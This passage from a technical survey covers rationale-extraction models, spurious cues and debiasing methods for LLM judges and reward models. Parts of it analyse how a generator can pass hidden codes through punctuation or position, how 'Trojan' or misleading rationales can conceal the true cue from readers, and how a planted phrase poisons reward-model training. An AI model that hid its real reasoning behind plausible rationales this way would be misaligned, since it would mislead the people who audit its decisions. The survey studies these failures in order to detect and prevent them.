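More recent work still builds its environments by hand. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests invariant risk minimization on text classifiers, using a planted cue that differs in strength between two training environments and is reversed in the test environment. Unlike earlier work, it distinguishes cues by how they arise. In one set-up, the label determines which token the experimenters insert. In another, they keep only some examples, and this selection creates a correlation between cue and label.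 Filtering a preference dataset could produce a spurious cue in the same way, even if no annotator responded to it.

### Judging a rationale by what is left without it

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, object that dividing data into environments requires prior knowledge of the cues and can address only those someone has thought of. They also see a problem with adding any penalty to the basic criterion. If the penalty is too weak, the generator still selects spurious cues over meaningless words, and if it is too strong, it outweighs the difference between meaningless words and real evidence.

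Their alternative needs no environments and ignores how well the selected words predict the label. Instead, it looks at what happens to the prediction when those words are gone. The generator chooses the rationale Z that maximises

D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X without Z) )

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the two distributions differ more. Liu, Deng and colleagues call this the maximum remaining discrepancy criterion. Removing Z changes the probabilities only if Z contains the real evidence. If Z is a spurious cue or meaningless filler, the real evidence is still in the text after Z is removed, so the probabilities do not change.

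The paper illustrates spurious correlation with a beer whose brand is either good or bad. The remarks about appearance and about taste each match the quality of the brand with a probability of 0.9, and the appearance rating matches the appearance remark with a probability of 0.9. Taste has no influence on the rating, but because of the brand, a favourable taste remark still makes a good appearance rating 75.6 percent likely. The two criteria value the remarks as follows, in natural logarithms:

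| Selected words | Basic criterion: information about the label | New criterion: average change after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance remark | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Taste remark | 0.14 | 0 |
| Filler | 0 | 0 |

The basic criterion also ranks the appearance remark first here, so a perfect search would find it. But training improves the selection in small steps, so a generator that begins with filler can lower its loss by moving to the taste remark, and may get stuck there. Under the new criterion, the taste remark is no better than filler, so moving to it wouldn't lower the loss.

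In practice, a single predictor learns to predict the label both from the full text and from the text without the rationale, and the generator tries to make these two predictions differ. Because the predictor is never trained on the rationale alone, the method loses the original design's main guarantee, that unselected words cannot affect the prediction. The selected words suggest what the labels depend on, but a predictor that uses only those words would require training another model on the extracts, as FRESH does.

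The criterion assumes that, once the real evidence is known, nothing else in the text carries information about the label. This is true of the taste remark, which is connected to the rating only through the brand, but not of a cue that the label itself produces. In the first environment of Chang and colleagues' example, a favourable smell remark and a favourable overall verdict together make a good rating 98.8 percent likely. The probability is lower with only one of them, and it is the same whichever one it is, so the criterion cannot choose between them. For a grader trained on forum posts, such a cue could be the words "Edit: thanks for all the upvotes", which an author adds because readers liked the answer.

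Repetition is another difficulty. If an essay makes its decisive point twice, removing one passage may change nothing, so a selection gets no credit under the criterion until it covers both. Like the invariant method, the criterion also keeps any feature the annotators responded to directly, including tidy formatting.

Liu, Deng and colleagues tested the criterion on six sets of beer and hotel reviews, at three rationale lengths, by comparing the selected words with those humans had marked. The largest gain over the strongest competing method was for beer palate with about 10 percent of the words selected, where F1 was 63.5 against 53.1. For beer appearance at 30 percent, the difference was only 0.1 points, 73.5 against 73.4. For hotel cleanliness at 10 percent, a method that injects noise into the rationales scored higher, 37.6 against 36.6.

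These results came from small recurrent networks. With BERT, a larger pretrained network, the criterion again beat the methods it was compared with, but its F1 for appearance at 10 percent was lower than with the recurrent network (54.6 against 65.7) and varied a lot between runs. A stronger language model therefore doesn't automatically improve the criterion's results.

The same paper lists a score of 62.8 for the invariant method on appearance at 20 percent, below the basic method's 73.5. This appears to contradict Chang and colleagues, but Liu, Deng and colleagues copied the invariant method's figure from another publication, so the two figures may come from different set-ups. They also did not restrict training to the most strongly correlated reviews, which probably helps explain why the basic method scored so much higher than the 12.31 it got in the earlier study. Neither comparison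 settles which method would work better on a grader's data.

Other researchers have also moved away from selecting words by how well they predict the label. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) proposes finding the rationale by probing how a network uses its input. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) use a statistical independence test to select words from clinical notes for estimating treatment effects.

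### Does selection protect against inserted text?

Someone may also add text to mislead a grader, such as a sentence in an essay that praises the essay. Unlike a cue in the training data, this sentence may be new to the grader. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a generator would leave such text out and so keep it from the predictor.

Each attack inserted one sentence into each test example without changing the correct label. Random words and unrelated sentences from Wikipedia lowered scores by only 1 to 2 percent. Sentences written to resemble the task, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable review of a beer's appearance, lowered scores more. The table gives the scores before and after this stronger attack, averaged over insertions at the beginning and at the end. VIB and SPECTRA are rationale models. All three models use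 BERT, and none of them trained on human-marked rationales.

| Task | Full-text model | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |

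On the beer reviews, rationale selection prevented most of the damage from the attack. On four of the five tasks, the rationale models lost fewer points than the full-text model, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the approach is promising. But comparing drops can make a model that started with a lower score look better than it is. On SQuAD, both rationale models still scored below the full-text model after the attack, and so did SPECTRA on FEVER.

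On hotel cleanliness, the rationale models did much worse than the full-text model, and SPECTRA fell almost to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues traced this to the words the models selected. When they inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when the adjective was "old" or "new". A VIB model trained on beer reviews selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from the sentence about tea only 20.5 percent of the time. The hotel model had apparently learned to treat "dirty" as important regardless of what it described. Once the generator has selected the adjective and dropped "my car", the predictor cannot detect the mistake.

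The position of the added sentence also affected the score. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence was at the end of the passage, and to 40.9 when it was at the beginning.

Training on human-marked rationales made the model more vulnerable to the inserted sentence. On MultiRC, it raised VIB's agreement with the human-marked sentences from 15.8 to 36.1, but also raised the rate at which VIB selected the inserted sentence from 35.8 to 58.7 percent. The drop in accuracy grew from 1.8 to 5.0 points. A rationale model can therefore look more plausible on ordinary texts and yet be easier to mislead.

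Chen and colleagues taught the generator what to leave out by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalising it for selecting them. On FEVER, this raised VIB's accuracy under attack from 82.6 to 87.0 percent, almost the same as without an attack. The share of cases in which it selected the human-marked evidence and left out the inserted sentence rose from 31.8 to 65.4 percent. The training helped against attack sentences written to resemble the claims being checked, even though the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to those claims. The test did not include cues that were already correlated with the labels in training, and the method may be less suitable for those.

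A correct score under attack also does not guarantee that the rationale stayed the same. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) notes that earlier defences aimed to keep the prediction stable, and studies attacks on the rationale itself, using five datasets. Such an attack on a grader could change the words a teacher sees as the basis for an essay's mark without changing the mark.

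## How can the generator and predictor invent a cue of their own?

The spurious cues in the previous section were already in the data, but a rationale model can also create one during training from words or punctuation unrelated to the label. The generator reads the whole text, so it can work out the label itself and then select words that signal the answer to the predictor.

### A code made of punctuation

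Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe the simplest case of this failure, which researchers call degeneration. The generator selects one comma from every text of the first class and one full stop from every text of the second. Nearly all texts contain both marks, so the presence of either one doesn't indicate the class. But a predictor that has learned which mark the generator selects for each class can classify the texts as accurately as the generator can. The selection is short, so it incurs only a small length penalty. If the objective sets a target length, the generator can reach it by selecting more commas.

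The comma is a faithful rationale for the predictor, but it does not explain why reviewers gave their ratings, let alone why a separate grader gave its scores. Liu and colleagues give a real example in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. A reviewer who liked the look of a beer described it as "murky, semi-opaque honey", but the basic method selected a full stop as the rationale. They call the example cherry-picked, so it shows that degeneration happens but not how often.

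### How a correlation arises in clean data

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 favourable and 1,000 unfavourable reviews, and all of them contain a comma and a full stop. Early in training, the generator happens to select the full stop in 60 percent of the favourable reviews and 40 percent of the unfavourable ones. Otherwise it selects the comma. The predictor then receives a full stop 1,000 times, and 600 of those reviews are favourable:

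P(favourable | the review contains a full stop) = 0.5

P(favourable | generator g selected the full stop) = 0.6

Liu and colleagues trace degeneration to the difference between P(Y, Z) and P(Y, Z | g), where Y is the label, Z is the rationale and g is a generator with particular weights. Earlier work treated the pairs of rationale and label as samples from P(Y, Z), but they come from P(Y, Z | g). Even if Y and Z are independent in the data, they may not be independent once g is fixed. This generator's selection of the full stop is informative even though the full stop itself is not, because the selection depends on the whole review.

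Training then strengthens the correlation. The predictor learns to assign a 0.6 probability to "favourable" when it sees a full stop. For a favourable review, selecting the full stop now gives a loss of −log 0.6 = 0.51, while selecting the comma gives −log 0.4 = 0.92, so the generator learns to select the full stop more often. For an unfavourable review, the comma gives the lower loss, so the generator learns to select that instead. The predictor becomes more confident in response, and a small accidental correlation can grow until the punctuation mark alone is enough to identify the label every time.

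Liu and colleagues also tested whether a predictor would learn from meaningless selections. They removed the prediction loss from the generator's objective, so it selected a random 10 percent of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews for aroma, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on the full text. On the same fragments, the full-text predictor was only about 58 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50. They conclude that the fragments contained very little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

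The first predictor did not generalise well to validation reviews, so it had probably memorised many of the training fragments. Memorisation is a different problem from a code, which would keep working on new reviews and which a generator cannot produce by selecting at random. But with memorisation, a useless selection can still have a low training loss, so training does little to make the generator select real evidence. The 58 percent may also underestimate how much information the fragments contained, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments.

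### Extra modules and shared networks

Yu and colleagues introduced the complement predictor in 2019 to fix degeneration. It predicts the label from the words the generator doesn't select. If the generator selects only a full stop, the remaining words still contain the whole description of the beer, so the complement predictor does well. This raises the generator's loss until the description moves into the rationale. The pressure is weaker for a long review that repeats its verdict.

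Another repair makes the generator and predictor share an encoder, the network that turns words into internal vectors. The encoder has to represent whole reviews well enough for the generator to choose from them, which makes it harder for the predictor to specialise in punctuation. Liu and colleagues consider this the most effective of the earlier repairs, but they also cite Zheng and colleagues (2022), who argue that degeneration is more complex than people thought and that some of the repairs cannot rule it out.

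Chang and colleagues instead train two generators and a discriminator for each class. For the favourable class, the factual generator selects words from favourable reviews and the counterfactual generator selects words from unfavourable ones. The discriminator guesses which generator a selection came from, and both generators try to make it answer "factual". Suppose the factual generator selects a word in a share f of favourable reviews, and the word occurs in a share u of unfavourable reviews. The counterfactual generator's best response is to select it in a share

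min(f, u)

of the unfavourable reviews. If "delicious" occurs in 30 percent of favourable reviews and 5 percent of unfavourable ones, the factual generator can select it 30 percent of the time and its opponent only 5 percent, so the discriminator has something to go on. A full stop occurs everywhere, so the opponent can always match it and the factual generator gains nothing by selecting it.

Chang and colleagues conclude that their method will not degenerate, but they assume that a text is an unordered collection of words that occur independently of each other within a class, and that the generators select each word independently. Real generators are neural networks that process words in order and can make one selection depend on another, so the conclusion may not hold for them.

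### An attacker that searches for the code

Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a network that selects words as the generator does but tries to make the predictor give the wrong label. With two classes, it minimises

H_c(1 − Y, f_p(f_a(X)))

where f_a is the attacker, f_p the predictor and H_c the cross-entropy. If the predictor takes a full stop to mean "favourable", the attacker only has to select a full stop from an unfavourable review. If the predictor relies on phrases such as "a lovely amber colour", the attacker will rarely find one there.

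The predictor then has to learn that the attacker's selection Z_A says nothing about the label. The following term is added to its usual loss:

H_c([0.5, 0.5], f_p(Z_A))

The term is lowest, at 0.69, when the predictor gives both labels 50 percent probability, and rises to 1.52 when it gives one label 95 percent. Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the generator and predictor. With more than two classes, the attacker's target is a random wrong class, and the predictor's target gives every class the same probability.

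An unfavourable review may contain some real praise, and if the attacker selects it, the predictor will learn to take praise less seriously. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. Suppose a phrase occurs in a share a of favourable reviews and a share b of unfavourable ones, there are equally many of both, and the generator and attacker select it from those reviews whenever they can. The predictor's probability of "favourable" then settles at

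1 − b / (2a + 2b)

This is 0.95 for a phrase of praise that occurs in 90 percent of favourable reviews and 10 percent of unfavourable ones. It cannot fall below 0.75 as long as the phrase is at least as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones.

The same formula also gives 0.75 for a full stop that occurs in every review, so the correction does not completely remove the code's effect on the predictor, but it does make the code less useful than real evidence. On a favourable review, the loss is now −log 0.75 = 0.29 if the generator selects the full stop and −log 0.95 = 0.05 if it selects the praise.

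Liu and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often the predictor gave the wrong label to the attacker's selection. They describe this attack success rate as remarkably high on the beer reviews without the correction. With the correction, it was about 50 percent, as expected if the predictor were guessing. The high rate alone does not prove that the predictor had learned a meaningless code, because the attacker may also have found real remarks that pointed the other way.

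The next table gives the F1 overlap between the rationales and the words humans marked, when the rationale models select about 10 percent of the text. The last two columns are for llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a small language model from Meta. It could choose rationales of any length.

| Reviews | Basic method | With attacker | Shared encoder | With attacker | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
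| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 60.2 | 15.7 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 20.6 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 50.4 | 16.4 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 41.1 |

The attacker also helped on all three beer aspects when the rationale was 20 or 30 percent of the text. Across the nine combinations of aspect and rationale length, it improved the basic method by 0.9 to 9.0 points and the shared encoder by 1.8 to 6.9 points. With BERT as the network, it raised the shared encoder's score for appearance from 26.4 to 33.6, so the problem is not limited to small recurrent networks.

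All text experiments used a single random seed, so a gain like the 0.2 points for hotel location could be due to chance. The largest gain, for hotel service, is also uncertain because Liu and colleagues copied the basic method's hotel scores from an earlier paper. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single gain.

The comparison with Llama is less informative. The researchers either fine-tuned Llama on the labels alone or showed it two example texts with their rationales. When its output had the wrong format, they used GPT-3.5 to extract the rationale. On the hotel reviews, Llama did about as well as the rationale models. The result also depends on the rationale length chosen. For beer appearance, the basic method with the attacker scored below the fine-tuned Llama when rationales were 10 percent of the text, but reached 76.2 when they were 20 percent.

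None of these F1 scores can show that a code is gone, because a generator can select a sensible phrase and still use that choice to send information to the predictor.

### The position of a selection can carry the answer

A code does not need special tokens. Masking turns unselected words into rows of zeros, so the predictor can tell where in the text the selected words were. Take an essay of eight sentences and a scale of eight grades. Selecting one of the eight sentences can transmit

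log₂ 8 = 3 bits

which is enough to name any grade. The generator reads the essay, decides on grade 6 and selects the sixth sentence. The predictor outputs 6, whatever the sentence says. Longer selections can carry much more. Choosing 14 words from a beer review of 145 words can transmit over 60 bits, and a good-or-bad label needs only one.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the usual objective favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. Any further feature would add to the length penalty without improving the prediction.

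Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. L2X, a method that trains its generator and predictor together, selected one of the 784 pixels in each image and classified 96.0 percent of the digits correctly. They then trained a separate evaluator on random selections that included each pixel with a probability of one half. Because these selections did not depend on the image, the evaluator could not learn a code. It classified 11.4 percent of the digits correctly from L2X's single pixels, barely above guessing among ten digits.

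Training a new classifier on L2X's selections would not have exposed the problem, because the new classifier could have learned the same code. For the same reason, when FRESH trains a new classifier on its extracts, high accuracy does not rule out a code in the selections.

Jethani and colleagues propose a fix called REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random selections of features, just as the evaluator is trained. The generator then has to select features that this predictor can already use. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8 percent accurate with its own predictor and 86.7 percent accurate with the evaluator. Two radiologists also ranked its selections on chest X-rays well above those from three jointly trained methods.

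Position codes undermine the "certification of exclusion", the guarantee that unselected words don't affect a prediction. Suppose the second sentence of the essay contains a serious mistake, and the generator selects the third sentence to signal grade 3. If the writer corrects the mistake, the generator selects the sixth sentence instead, and the grade rises to 6. The second sentence changed the grade even though the predictor never received it. The guarantee therefore holds for the predictor but not for the whole model. Editing the unselected words and rerunning both modules tests for this influence.

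### Do select-then-predict models mislead by design?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call models that select words and then predict from them "inherently misleading" because of how readers interpret the selected words. A reader may see them as a summary from which the model drew its conclusion, or as evidence for a conclusion that the model had already reached. The design doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct, because the generator may compute a prediction first, hidden from the reader, and then select words that lead the predictor to the same prediction.

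Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect, as the punctuation and position codes do. To test whether such codes are possible in real models, they tried to predict a model's decisions from its mask alone, without any words. For the method of Lei and colleagues, the predictions were correct 69 percent of the time on film reviews from IMDB, where guessing gives 50 percent. For FRESH, the figure was 54 percent. They caution that the predictor may not use this information. Reviewers may also put praise and criticism in different places, which would make positions informative without any code.

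A second failure, the dominant selector, is harder to notice because the rationale looks reasonable. Their example is a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the generator has learned that reviews mentioning Iran tend to be negative. It chooses the label "negative" because of the word "Iran" but selects "disappointed" as the rationale, perhaps because it was trained to imitate human rationales and people avoid giving a country as a reason.

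Suppose 60 percent of reviews with "disappointed" are negative, since some say "not disappointed", and 90 percent of reviews with both "disappointed" and "Iran" are negative. If the generator selects "disappointed" only when the review also mentions Iran, the predictor will learn that the word signals a negative review 90 percent of the time, and so benefit from the cue without receiving it. This is the worst case for anyone who hopes to find spurious cues by reading rationales, because the rationale contains a respectable reason and leaves out the cue. An essay grader could similarly mark down an essay for its dialect but highlight a spelling mistake.

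Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order of selection and prediction. The predictor first makes its decision from the full text. A selector then picks words, and the model checks that the predictor makes the same decision from those words alone. The selection therefore can't cause the decision, and accuracy does not drop. By contrast, the three select-then-predict methods they compared on IMDB made 13 to 22 percent more errors than similar full-text models.

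The highlighted words are then guaranteed to support the decision, but not to be the reason for it. In the film review, "disappointed" could pass the check even if "Iran" had caused the decision on the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the words need not cover all the evidence the predictor used. Their proposal therefore limits what a highlight is taken to show, but it would not expose the spurious cue.

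The attacker and REAL-X address another part of the problem by discouraging arbitrary codes, but they are less suited to handling the dominant selector. "Disappointed" does suggest a negative review, so even a predictor trained on random selections will respond to it, and the generator can still choose it because of "Iran". Preventing this requires limiting what can influence the generator's choice.

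### Label leakage and feature leakage

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines such a limit. A generator has label leakage if knowing that it chose the selected features changes the probability of the label beyond what their values imply. It has feature leakage if that knowledge changes the probabilities of the hidden values.

One of their examples fits a small exam. A student answers two questions, each answer is right half of the time independently of the other, and the mark is the number of right answers. The generator shows the predictor at most one answer:

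| Student's answers | What the predictor receives | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | The first answer, which is right | 2 |
| Only the second right | The second answer, which is right | 1 |
| Only the first right | The second answer, which is wrong | 1 |
| Both wrong | Nothing | 0 |

The predictor can give every mark correctly, even though a right first answer alone should make marks of 1 and 2 equally likely. The predictor can determine that the mark is 2, which is label leakage, and that the hidden second answer is right, which is feature leakage.

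Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a generator has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it selects. If two texts agree on the selected words, the generator must be equally likely to make that selection in both. The exam generator breaks this rule because whether it shows a right first answer depends on the second answer. The film-review generator also breaks it, because it would not select "disappointed" if the review were about Hawaii.

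Their method, SUWR, follows the rule by revealing features in steps. Each step depends only on what earlier steps have revealed, and revealed features stay revealed. Nothing has been revealed before the first step, so that step works the same way for every input. An essay grader built this way might always reveal the opening sentence first and then decide whether to reveal another one or stop.

To test existing methods, they constructed a problem with ten binary features and calculated the best possible trade-off between accuracy and the number of selected features without leakage. All four methods they compared with SUWR, including REAL-X, beat this limit, which is possible only with leakage. REAL-X's predictor cannot learn an arbitrary code, but its generator still reads every feature and can choose which values to show. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

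SUWR guarantees that hidden words did not influence its own predictor, but this does not extend to other graders, and a selected word may still be a spurious cue. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and small images, and they note that long inputs may need many steps. Starting without seeing any of the text could also be a serious handicap, since the decisive sentence may be anywhere.

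### Filling the gaps with random values

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies features that act as a switch. In its example, the temperature determines whether a café's profit depends on sales of hot or iced drinks. If the model always replaces an unselected value with zero, the generator can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a missing temperature means warm weather. The predictions stay just as good and the selections become shorter, so this solution scores better on the usual objective.

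They prove that the switch can be missing from the rationale at least as often as its most common state occurs. If 70 percent of days are warm, the temperature can be missing on at least 70 percent of days. In experiments with two equally common states, this figure was 50 percent. Two older methods included the switch only slightly more often than the 50 percent the code would produce, INVASE about 51 percent of the time and L2X about 58 percent.

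Hide&Seek replaces the unselected values with random draws from the data, so that the predictor cannot tell which values were removed. Ellinson and colleagues say that leakage is impossible if the mask keeps or replaces each value completely and the replacements are drawn from their distribution given the selected values. The model they ran meets neither condition, because it blends real and random values and draws each replacement without regard to the selected values. They therefore rely on experiments for this version, in which it included the switch more than 99 percent of the time, even when the features were strongly correlated.

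Even the ideal version blocks only codes that depend on recognising a gap. Suppose a student passes if the first of two answers is right, and the second is right half the time regardless of the first. The generator always hides the first answer. It keeps the second only if both answers are right or both are wrong, and otherwise the program replaces it with a coin flip. The second answer the predictor sees then matches the first in 75 percent of cases, because it matches whenever the generator kept it, which is half the time, and in half of the remaining cases by chance. The predictor can therefore predict the result from it with 75 percent accuracy, although the real second answer has no connection with passing.

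This is label leakage by the 2024 definition, because the generator's choice depends on the hidden first answer. Ellinson and colleagues also list REAL-X as free of leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues, using a different test, found that it leaks. REAL-X always selected the switch feature, but it still performed better than a model without leakage could.

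## How are spurious cues removed from LLM judges and reward models, and do they stay removed?

Researchers have tried to remove spurious cues by changing a grader's internal representation, training data or instructions, or by adjusting its scores afterwards. Rationale extraction has had little direct influence on the graders that developers use today. No published study seems to have trained a word-selecting generator on an LLM judge's verdicts, although the method would allow it.

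### Cues that a word mask cannot drop

A mask can only leave out words, so it cannot remove other cues that influence graders, such as the order of the answers. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, the usual remedy is to swap the answers and run the judge again.

Masking also fails to hide length. The common penalty makes the generator select a fixed share of each text. At 10 percent, it selects 20 words from a 200-word answer and 40 from a 400-word answer, so the predictor can tell which answer was longer by counting the selected words. Selecting a fixed number of words and deleting the empty rows would hide the length from the predictor. But the generator would still see the whole text, and its length could influence which words the generator selects.

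A mask can remove formatting such as bullets and headings, but the short, parallel phrases that remain may still look like a list. Style is harder to mask than formatting because it is spread over the whole text. For example, a machine translation may contain no single word that identifies it as one.

### Filtering vectors instead of words

Among methods for LLM judges, DIBJudge is the most similar to rationale extraction. It filters an internal representation of the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* to correct judges' preference for machine-translated text.

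They first measured this preference in GPT-4o. In each of 30 languages, the judge compared 200 human-written references with machine versions made by translating them into another language and back. Every pair appeared in both orders. Bias severity is the share of consistent verdicts (those that did not change with the order) in which the judge chose the machine version. Severity was low in languages with plenty of training text and much higher in languages with little.

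Machine versions won more often when their internal representation was closer to that of English text and when they were easier to predict from an English translation. These are correlations, but Zhang and colleagues treat both features as spurious factors that a judge should ignore.

DIBJudge passes the input X through two encoders. One produces the relevant part Z_r, and the other the bias part Z_b. The judge receives its instructions and Z_r, and generates the verdict Y from them. Z_b has a role only in training, which aims to minimise

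−I(Y; Z_r) + β · I(X; Z_r) − γ · I(S; Z_b) + λ · I(Z_r; Z_b)

The first term is the maximum mutual information criterion again: Z_r should predict the verdict. The other three do the filtering, with weights β, γ and λ:

- I(X; Z_r) measures how much of the text Z_r retains. Penalising it compresses Z_r.
- I(S; Z_b) measures how much Z_b reveals about the spurious variable S. Rewarding it draws the cue into Z_b.
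- I(Z_r; Z_b) measures the overlap between the two parts. Penalising it keeps the contents of Z_b out of Z_r.

Compression alone is not enough, because a simple cue may take less information to encode than a text's meaning. The developers therefore have to specify S before training. They use two auxiliary tasks as proxies for it. One trains Z_b to capture how closely a text aligns with English, and the other trains it to predict which of several probability bands the text falls into.

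Training again uses computable substitutes for these information terms. Each element of Z_r is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the encoder. The compression penalty for one element is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every text, the element carries no information and the penalty is zero. An element with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a penalty of 2.32, so it has to improve the verdict enough to offset it.

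To reduce the overlap between Z_r and Z_b, training penalises the squared covariance between every element of one and every element of the other. This penalty approximates their mutual information if they are jointly normal and only weakly dependent. Otherwise it can miss a dependence. For example, if an element of Z_r is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and an element of Z_b is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first completely determines the second.

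Zhang and colleagues compared DIBJudge with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that only compresses. They had named translation as the spurious cue, and the auxiliary tasks did not include length or self-preference (favouring the model's own answers).

| Measure (lower is better) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Compression only | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for machine translation | 0.247 | 0.168 | 0.083 |
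| Correlation between length and rating | 0.553 | 0.482 | 0.314 |
| Self-preference | 0.314 | 0.276 | 0.219 |

They conclude that the method filters superficial cues in general. It reduced all three, but about a third of the named bias remained, compared with 57 percent of the length correlation and 70 percent of the self-preference. Some of the length correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better.

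The filtering did not reduce accuracy. On a multilingual benchmark of preference pairs, DIBJudge was right 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 88.6 percent for a judge built on the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained on the same data.

It is less clear why the method works. When Zhang and colleagues used the overlap penalty alone, bias severity was 0.053, lower than with compression and bias capture together (0.091) and not far above the full method (0.031). But without the bias-capture term, Z_b need not contain signs of translation, so keeping Z_r separate from it should not help this much. The full method's score varies from 0.031 to 0.147 across the paper's experiments, so only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful.

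The judge bases its decision on Z_r, as a rationale model bases its decision on selected words. But Z_r is a sequence of vectors, each of which may combine information from anywhere in the text, so a teacher couldn't read it to find out why a student got a low mark. DIBJudge can therefore weaken a cue without giving a reason for any verdict, while a rationale can expose a cue that the grader still uses. Even a readable Z_r would explain only the newly trained judge, not GPT-4o, where Zhang and colleagues first measured the bias.

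### Training a reward model without naming the cue

Developers often do not know which cue to name. Two methods for reward models try to remove spurious cues without this knowledge, one by changing the network and the other by changing the training data.

CausalRM, the method that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, first splits the language model's internal state h into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Training then works as follows:

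1. The scoring layer receives only the causal part and learns from the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A compression penalty like DIBJudge's limits how much this part retains.
2. A decoder reconstructs h from both parts together, so whatever is missing from one part tends to end up in the other.
3. An adversary, which is a second scoring layer, learns to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal part. Its gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the non-causal part useless for this prediction.

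This procedure uses no information about which features cause a preference and which merely accompany it. A spurious cue that predicts the labels would help the adversary, so training pushes the encoder to move it out of the non-causal part. Training the decoder then favors keeping the cue in the causal part, where it can affect the score. Only the compression penalty discourages this. The objective therefore does not guarantee that the "causal" part contains only causal features, as intended.

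In practice, CausalRM still resisted a planted cue. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94 percent of the time. In the test pairs, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, but CausalRM's by only 1.7. InfoRM, an older method that compresses the internal state without splitting it, lost 4.0 points, so compression may be responsible for much of the protection.

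The improvement was smaller on ordinary pairs. CausalRM's accuracy was 70.1 percent on mathematics and 72.3 percent on dialogue, compared with 67.9 and 70.6 percent for the standard model. CausalRM gained 2.6 points in each domain on datasets outside the training distribution.

Yang and colleagues also grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. CausalRM's averages barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores. This is evidence that CausalRM depends less on length, but the groups contain different solutions to different problems. Padding a solution and scoring it again would test this more directly.

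*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds counterfactual edits to the training data. In its method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities relevant to each question, such as accuracy or conciseness, then rewrites answers to change one quality at a time. A good answer rewritten to be less accurate should score lower than the original, and a poor answer rewritten to be more accurate should score higher.

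These pairs teach the reward model what should matter. To teach it what should not, Crome combines two answers with an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. In one example, two summaries of the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear below a question about two standards for serial cables. Neither answers the question, so neither deserves a higher score for being longer or better formatted. If d is the difference between the two scores, the Bradley-Terry loss for a target of 50 percent is

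−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when one answer leads by two points. A reward model that always adds two points for a list would therefore have a higher loss, even though no one had specified lists as a problem.

However, the reward model also takes the question as input, so it could learn to ignore length when both answers are off topic and still reward it when they are relevant. The rewrites can also change more than intended. In an example about the causes of global warming, the version rewritten for accuracy is also longer, so this pair teaches the model to prefer length too. A second rewrite, for conciseness, pushes the model toward shorter answers. And if the language model treats neat formatting as a genuine quality, Crome will train the reward model to reward it.

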